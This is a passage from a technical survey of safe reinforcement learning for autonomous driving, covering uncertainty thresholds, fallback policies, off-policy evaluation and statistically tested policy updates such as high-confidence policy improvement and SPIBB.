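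If the confidence threshold is too strict, the learned policy may never act, and this is easy to overlook. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a more general study of reinforcement learning, combined learned rules with a fallback policy and initially admitted only rules with at least 90% confidence. So few rules qualified that the fallback made every decision in the test. The combined system would have looked as safe as the fallback because the two behaved identically. Developers should therefore report how often the learned policy acts, preferably with a separate figure for rare cases.

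*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) describes fixed uncertainty thresholds as impractical because nobody knows the size of the uncertainty in advance and it changes as the policy learns. Instead, the agent asks an expert policy for help during training whenever its uncertainty is above a chosen percentile of recent values. In simulated intersections, this and the paper's other changes raised the success rate by 5–7% over the standard method. But because the threshold is relative to recent values, setting it at the 95th percentile triggers a request on about one step in twenty, whether the agent handles all recent situations well or none of them. A relative threshold is acceptable for guiding training, but it is a poor test of whether an action is safe on the road.

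Other methods avoid a hard cut-off. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that hand-picked switching thresholds depend too much on the scenario. They use a control barrier function, a rule that limits how quickly the car may use up its safety margin. In a simple version, a margin of *h* metres must still be at least (1 − λ)h at the next step. With a margin of 10 metres, λ = 0.2 lets it shrink to 8 metres and λ = 0.05 only to 9.5. Their system makes the limit stricter as uncertainty rises, and in simulated intersections it balanced safety and efficiency better than the alternatives they tested. Someone still has to choose how strongly the limit responds to uncertainty, but a small error in that choice no longer changes the car's behaviour abruptly.

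### Changing policies in mid-manoeuvre

A car that chooses between two policies ten times a second can switch back and forth within one turn. Going now and waiting for the next gap may each work, for example, but a mixture of the two can leave the car stopped in the oncoming lane. Sudden braking is also hard for drivers behind to anticipate.

UBRL reduces the physical effect of rapid changes of plan by making each new path continue from the previous one with the same position, speed and acceleration. Zhou and colleagues say these changes therefore have little effect on the car's movement. This prevents jerks, but the car can still hesitate, as it did when it braked almost to a standstill in the junction.

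UBRL also helps with this problem by calculating its learning target as if the baseline takes over at the next step. The value of pulling out therefore includes the risk that the baseline brakes halfway across. The highway agent's values leave out the possibility that the uncertainty limit forces it to brake mid-manoeuvre, because they are calculated as if the agent can keep choosing its highest-rated actions.

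*Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) describes a planner that shifts control gradually. As uncertainty rises, the planner draws more of its proposed manoeuvres from a rule-based safety expert and fewer from a learned one. It also takes its previous weighting into account so that the balance does not change too abruptly. The safety expert works directly from the sensor observations, so errors in the learned model of the surroundings do not affect both experts.

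Abouelazm and colleagues limit switching by letting the expert act for several steps at a time, so that it can complete a coherent manoeuvre. A pause follows in which the agent cannot ask for help, which keeps it from depending on the expert. They designed this rule for training in a simulator. On the road, a pause could force the car to rely on the learned policy when its estimates are least reliable.

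## Accepting an update only after a statistical test

Developers can decide once, before installing a candidate policy, whether it should replace the old one, rather than having the car choose between the two at every decision. They test the candidate statistically on recorded drives and install it only if there is strong enough evidence that it is at least as good as the old policy.

Researchers call the goal safe policy improvement. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, define it as

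P( J(π_new) ≥ J(π_old) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where J is the expected return over a drive, ζ is the loss that developers are willing to tolerate, and δ is the risk they accept of a larger one. With ζ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at most one run of the algorithm in twenty may produce a policy whose return is more than 0.01 below the old one's. Chance comes in because every run learns from a different collection of drives, and some collections are misleading.

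"Safe" here refers only to the return, not to the number of crashes.

### Estimating a return without driving

The old policy's drives contain some evidence about a candidate that has never driven, because the two policies would sometimes take the same actions. Using that evidence to estimate the candidate's return is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method is importance sampling, the same reweighting that developers use to estimate rare failures in simulation. It multiplies each recorded return by a weight:

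w = product over all steps of π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Suppose the old policy pulled out at once in 20 of 100 drives and succeeded in 18 of them. It waited in the other 80 and succeeded in 64, so its overall success rate was 82%. A candidate policy would pull out at once 60% of the time, so each drive in which the old policy pulled out at once gets a weight of 60/20 = 3, and each drive in which it waited gets a weight of 40/80 = 0.5. The candidate's estimated success rate is (3 × 18 + 0.5 × 64) / 100 = 86%.

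This estimate is correct on average if the old policy has some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. If the old policy never edges forward, its drives contain no data on how edging forward turns out, and no weight can make up for the missing data. A rule-based planner that always reacts the same way to a given situation therefore provides almost no evidence about a policy that would react differently.

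### From an estimate to a decision

An estimate of 86% from 100 drives could easily be wrong by several points. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) therefore proposed calculating a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return. Their second paper of that year, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turns the bound into a rule for updates. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded drives to find a promising candidate and the other four fifths to test it. If the lower bound reaches a level the user has chosen, such as the old policy's return, the algorithm outputs the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

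The test drives have to be separate from those used in the search, because the search picks the candidate that looks best on its own data, and luck is part of why it looks best. Testing even two candidates on the same drives, each with a 5% risk of wrongly passing, can raise the chance of wrongly passing at least one to 10%.

Thomas and colleagues compare three ways of calculating the bound, testing each on skewed data in 100,000 simulated trials at each sample size, with a permitted error rate of 5%. A concentration inequality makes no false assumptions but is very cautious, and it produced no errors. A t-test assumes that the average weighted return is normally distributed. It was also too cautious with small samples, but its error rate approached 5% as the sample size grew. A bootstrap draws thousands of new samples from the recorded drives and takes a low percentile of their averages,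 with a correction for skew. Its error rate stayed near 5% at sample sizes from 20 to 2,000.

That result favours the bootstrap, but Simão and colleagues describe the method as too optimistic. A likely reason is that resampling cannot produce kinds of drives that are missing from the data. If one drive in 1,000 has an enormous weight, a set of 26 drives will probably not include one, and then no sample drawn from that set can include one either.

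All three methods assume that future traffic will resemble the traffic in the data. Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantees are only approximate when it doesn't. For example, a policy that passes the test on summer recordings may still do worse on icy roads.

### A planner that tests its own updates

Hu and colleagues built this kind of test into a driving planner. It receives the positions and speeds of the car and six surrounding vehicles, and controls acceleration and steering directly. Training repeats the following cycle:

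1. The current policy completes 39 simulated drives.
2. The software puts 13 of them into a training set and 26 into a test set.
3. PPO's usual clipped objective adjusts the network on the training set, which produces a candidate.
4. The software calculates the candidate's importance-weighted return for each test drive.
5. A bootstrap with 2,000 new samples gives a lower bound on the candidate's return at 90% confidence.
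6. If this bound is above the current policy's average return on the test drives, the candidate becomes the current policy and the software clears both sets. Otherwise the current policy stays and another 39 drives are added to the data.

For example, the current policy might average 0.40, while the candidate has an estimate of 0.50 and a lower bound of 0.38. The planner rejects the candidate because its lower bound is below 0.40. After another round there are 52 test drives, and if the next candidate also has an estimate of 0.50, its lower bound is about 0.42, so it passes.

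Because the candidates come from PPO's own objective, comparing the planner with ordinary PPO shows fairly directly what the acceptance test adds. Both networks started from random weights.

### Cut-ins, braking and cruising

Hu and colleagues tested the planners in simulated motorway traffic, using two emergencies and a cruising test. In the first emergency, a truck 15 metres ahead in the next lane suddenly cuts in. In the second, a vehicle 10 metres ahead brakes hard. In the cruising test, the car must cover more than 1,000 metres of congested three-lane motorway without a collision. Each success rate comes from 100 test episodes.

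| Test | Success rate compared with PPO | Success rate compared with rule-based planner | Return compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck cutting in | +20 points | +73 points | +44.7% |
| Emergency braking | Equal | +100 points | +108.2% |
| Cruising | +21 points | +10 points | +64.4% |

During training, PPO's return rose and fell repeatedly, while the return of the planner with the test improved steadily. Each time the return fell, the PPO policy performed worse than earlier versions of itself. These falls do not show that reinforcement learning damaged a policy that could already drive before this training, because neither network could drive at the start.

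In cruising, PPO's success rate was 11 points below that of the rule-based planner, a fixed baseline. With 100 episodes per planner, the evidence for this gap is moderate at best. If the two planners succeeded in 90 and 79 episodes, equally good planners would differ by at least that much about 3% of the time. If they succeeded in 60 and 49, it would happen about 12% of the time. The 21-point gap between PPO and the tested planner is much less likely to be due to chance, at least for the particular policies that drove the episodes. Another training run might have produced a better or worse PPO policy.

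PPO's cruising result is also surprising because both learned planners had the rule-based planner as a fallback, which was meant to take over whenever the learned policy's return was lower. If the fallback was active in these tests, PPO should not have done worse than the rules alone. This may be because the fallback compares returns, while the success rate depends on collisions. The reward function subtracts 20 for a collision and adds up to 1.5 per step for speed, so the penalty for a crash cancels out the speed reward from about 13 steps at the speed limit, not counting any reward the car loses because the drive ends early. A faster policy could therefore have a higher return despite crashing more often.

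In the emergency tests, the planner's comfort and risk scores got worse early in training, while its driving became more aggressive and its total return increased. Both scores later recovered, but the final policy was still less comfortable and took more risks than the rule-based planner. Hu and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off for avoiding the collisions, and in an emergency it probably is.

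### Ten updates at 90% confidence

Hu and colleagues describe the planner's improvement as monotonic, but a test at 90% confidence cannot guarantee this over many updates. If each accepted update independently has a 90% chance of improving the planner, the chance that ten accepted updates all improve it is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

The original paper on high-confidence policy improvement wrongly stated that the chance of ever accepting a bad policy over *k* rounds was at most 2δ, which would be 20% here however long training continued. Thomas (2017) corrected the limit to *k*δ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With ten rounds and δ = 0.1, the corrected limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The 35% figure is not a guarantee either, because the rounds share training data and nobody had shown that they can be treated as independent. To keep the total risk over ten rounds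 at 10%, each test would need 99% confidence.

Even the 90% for a single accepted update is optimistic, because the test only limits how often a bad candidate passes. The share of accepted updates that are bad can be higher. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are slightly worse than the current policy and 10 are better. A test with a 10% error rate may accept nine of the worse ones. If it also accepts half of the better ones, nine of the 14 accepted updates make the policy worse.

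The planner also tests one candidate after another until one passes, keeping the test drives after each rejection and adding new ones. If the candidates are no better than the current policy and each has a 10% chance of passing, ten independent tests would let at least one through 65% of the time. Since the test sets overlap, the real figure is probably lower, but still above 10%. Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem within a round by using the test set only once. Hu and colleagues describe no correction for repeated tests.

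### Why long drives break the estimate

A drive's weight is the product of the ratios at each step, so small differences between the two policies compound. PPO's clipping range is usually 0.8 to 1.2. If every step of a five-second turn with 50 steps has a ratio of 1.2, the weight is 1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100. If every step has a ratio of 0.8, the weight is about 0.000014. Clipping does not keep ratios inside this range, so the real weights can be even more extreme. In a test set of 26 drives, one drive with a weight of 9,100 would almost entirely determine the result.

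Such uniform drives are unlikely, but milder variation still wastes most of the data. Suppose each step's ratio is 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The average weight is then exactly 1, but the average squared weight is 1.04⁵⁰ ≈ 7.1. As a rule of thumb, 500 recorded drives then provide about as much information as 500/7.1 ≈ 70 drives by the candidate itself. For a 20-second manoeuvre of 200 steps, the average squared weight is about 2,550, and the 500 drives provide less information than one drive by the candidate. Simão and colleagues describe this as variance that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

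In the 50-step example, a typical drive has a weight of only 0.36, and a few drives with very large weights bring the average up to 1. If a small test set contains none of those few, the estimated return is too close to zero. Thomas and colleagues scale returns from 0 to 1, so this error makes the candidate look worse, and the test is less likely to accept it. Hu and colleagues scale returns from −1 to 1. If the current policy averages −0.4 and the weights in the test set average 0.5, a candidate that is no better than the current policy gets an estimate of about −0.2, which looks like an improvement. This could happen early in training, when returns are low.

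Rejecting a candidate may make the problem worse. In the published algorithm, the network continues training from the rejected candidate instead of going back to the current policy. Successive candidates can therefore move further from the policy that collected the test drives, which makes the importance weights more extreme.

### An average bound and a rare case

Even without these problems, a bound on the overall return does not rule out worse performance in individual rare cases. In the earlier example with 10,000 encounters, the new policy halved the success rate in rare cases, but it would count as a safe policy improvement because the overall rate rose. Collecting more data would only strengthen the statistical evidence for accepting it.

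A situation that comes up once in 1,000 drives has only a 2.6% chance of appearing in a set of 26 test drives.

Developers could require a separate lower bound for each kind of rare case. But they would need enough recorded examples of each, because a test with only three would almost never accept a change. Running several tests would also require a stricter error limit for each one.

### Copying the old policy where examples are few

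Another approach restricts the candidate before it drives, using counts of the available data. Laroche and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). The baseline here is the policy that collected the data. Its rule, as Simão and colleagues state it, is

π_new(a | s) = π_old(a | s) if the data contains action a in state s fewer than N times

The new policy gives all the remaining probability to the well-documented action with the highest estimated value. The table uses invented figures to show the rule with N = 200 in two situations at a junction.

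| Situation | Action | Examples | Estimated success | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Wait | 600 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Ordinary traffic | Pull out | 300 | 88% | 30% | 90% |
| Ordinary traffic | Edge forward | 100 | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Cyclist on the wrong side | Wait | 12 | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| Cyclist on the wrong side | Pull out | 6 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
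| Cyclist on the wrong side | Edge forward | 2 | 50% | 10% | 10% |

In ordinary traffic, edging forward looks best but has too few examples, so SPIBB keeps its probability at 10%. It gives the other 90% to pulling out, which raises the estimated success rate from about 84% to 89%. With the cyclist, an ordinary algorithm would learn from six successes in six attempts to always pull out, but SPIBB leaves the policy unchanged.

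The rule would also have prevented the loss in the earlier parked-van example, where an update made the car pull out from behind the van at once. The old policy always crept out slowly, so the data contained no example of pulling out at once. After 30,000 drives, the car would have edged forward about 300 times. SPIBB could then make it edge forward on every drive while still copying the old policy's slow exit, which would raise its success rate from 80.1% to 90%.

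Unlike a bound on the average return, SPIBB therefore protects rare cases. However, it only limits what the car does in a rare state, not how often the car gets there. If the new policy pulls out more often in ordinary traffic, the car may also meet the cyclist in the middle of the junction more often.

### What the SPIBB guarantee requires

SPIBB has a proven limit on the loss. For a problem with S states and K actions, it is

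ζ = [4V_max / (1 − γ)] · √( (2/N) · ln(2 · S · K · 2^S / δ) ) − estimated improvement

where V_max is the highest possible value. Take a small problem with 50 states and four actions, returns between 0 and 1, γ = 0.995, δ = 0.05 and N = 200. The first term is then about 530, so the theorem permits a loss hundreds of times larger than any possible return. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require about 5.6 billion examples of an action in a state before the policy could change how often it takes it.

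This is a worst-case limit, and SPIBB does much better in experiments. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) compares several methods on randomly generated problems of exactly this size. It reports the average result and the average of the worst 1% of runs, which is a better guide to safety. With a strong baseline policy, basic reinforcement learning was among the best on average but did badly in its worst runs. High-confidence policy improvement performed poorly. SPIBB was safer than basic reinforcement learning, and the paper's softer version of SPIBB did better than the original on both measures.

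The softer version allows small changes where data is thin. For each state, it limits

Σ e(s, a) · | π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s) | ≤ ε

where the sum is over all actions and e(s, a) is the uncertainty about an action, which shrinks with the square root of its count. Suppose the uncertainty is 0.1 for actions with 100 examples and 0.5 for one with four examples, and ε is 0.1. The policy can then move 50 percentage points of probability between two well-documented actions, but only about 17 points from a well-documented action to the thinly documented one. With the cyclist, the car could try pulling out slightly more often instead of leaving its behaviour exactly as it was.

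Counting examples is harder when no two states are identical. In a simulated helicopter task, Nadjahi and colleagues replaced exact counts with an estimate based on how close a new state is to recorded ones. With 10,000 recorded steps and a well-chosen threshold, even the worst tenth of SPIBB runs had a higher average return than the old policy. Ordinary deep Q-learning had an average return of 0.22, and the worst tenth of its runs averaged −1, the penalty for flying too fast. These results are encouraging, but the proof does not cover neural networks. Distance between states can also be misleading in traffic, where a cyclist and a slow motorcyclist may have nearly the same position and speed but behave differently.

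SPIBB and importance sampling both require the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions, which logs of human driving do not include. Simão and colleagues estimate these probabilities by counting how often each action occurs in each state. They prove that SPIBB still has a guarantee with these estimates, but it permits a larger loss, which shrinks as the data grows. In a state with only two recorded drives, however, the estimated human policy just copies what those two drivers did.

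### The price of being sure

Each of these methods keeps the old behaviour when there is too little data to show that a change is safe. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm tends to need more data than ordinary reinforcement learning before it improves the policy. A SPIBB policy with an infinite threshold copies the old policy exactly, so it performs no better or worse.

Real improvements therefore take a long time to pass the test. Suppose an old policy is known to succeed in 90% of turns, and a candidate truly succeeds in 93%. If the candidate drove the car, it would have an even chance of passing a test at 90% confidence after about 120 drives. If it is tested on recordings of the old policy, with the 50-step weights from the earlier example, it needs about 10,000 recorded drives for the same chance. Off-policy evaluation avoids exposing other road users to 120 drives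 by an untested policy, but the car has to keep its less successful policy for much longer.

Testing also uses drives that could have gone into training. Hu and colleagues train on only a third of their drives, so reaching their limit of 400,000 training steps takes about 1.2 million steps of driving. They also tried confidence levels of 70%, 80% and 90%. Higher levels led to fewer accepted updates and steadier improvement.

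For rare cases, collecting enough data for the test can take impractically long. Suppose the old policy edges forward 1% of the time in a situation that occurs once in 10,000 drives. Collecting 200 examples of that action takes about 200 million drives. If the old policy handles the situation badly, the car will keep doing so throughout that time. A fleet or a simulator can collect examples faster, but only if developers let some cars take the uncertain action more often, which on public roads creates the risk the test was supposed to avoid.

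### Attempts to need less data

Developers can need less data if they use facts they already know about the problem. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool the examples from different states when the same unknown probabilities govern what happens next. For instance, a car might have pulled out 120 times at one roundabout entry and 90 times at another. Neither count reaches a threshold of 200, but if developers know that drivers yield with the same probability at both entries, they can use the combined count of 210, which passes it.

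Their other practical technique removes actions that cannot be optimal. The algorithm can discard an action without any data if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of another action. Together, the two techniques reduced the data SPIBB needed by about a factor of 100 in several small benchmark problems, including a grid world and a simulated taxi.

In three of the problems, some of the 1,024 runs ended with a policy worse than the old one, and these declines were more severe with pooling than with standard SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues explain that when states are pooled, a wrong estimate affects several of them at once. They point out that every decline was within the permitted loss, but the permitted loss in the taxi problem was about 2,895 points of return, so staying within it is a weak standard. A higher threshold reduced the declines and kept much of the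 saving in data.

The method also depends on the probabilities actually being the same in the situations that share them. If drivers yield 80% of the time at one roundabout entry and 40% at the other, the pooled estimate is about 63%, which is wrong for both. Such differences are realistic because driving customs vary by region.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that lets the learned policy decline to make a decision. The algorithm finds a group of policies that all perform almost as well as the best one on the training data. When these policies disagree, the learned policy abstains and the baseline policy decides. The algorithm then uses a separate data set to test whether the combined policy beats the baseline. It may test several candidates with different degrees of caution but, unlike the driving planner, it corrects for this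 by dividing the permitted error among them. With five candidates and a total of 5%, each test has a 1% error rate.

Across more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the algorithm kept its error rate at or below 5%. With 500 or fewer examples, a simpler method that tests the best-looking policy worked better. With 1,000 or more examples, the abstaining policy improved on the baseline more often and by a larger margin than the alternatives did, including two versions of high-confidence policy improvement.

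Sawarni and colleagues studied single decisions between two options, such as whether to give a patient a treatment, and tested the method on synthetic data. Each decision has only one probability ratio, so their setting avoids the problem of weights multiplying over a long drive. Their proofs also assume that the policy that collected the data chose each option with at least some minimum probability in every kind of case. A good driving policy violates this assumption wherever one option is dangerous, because it hardly ever takes that option.
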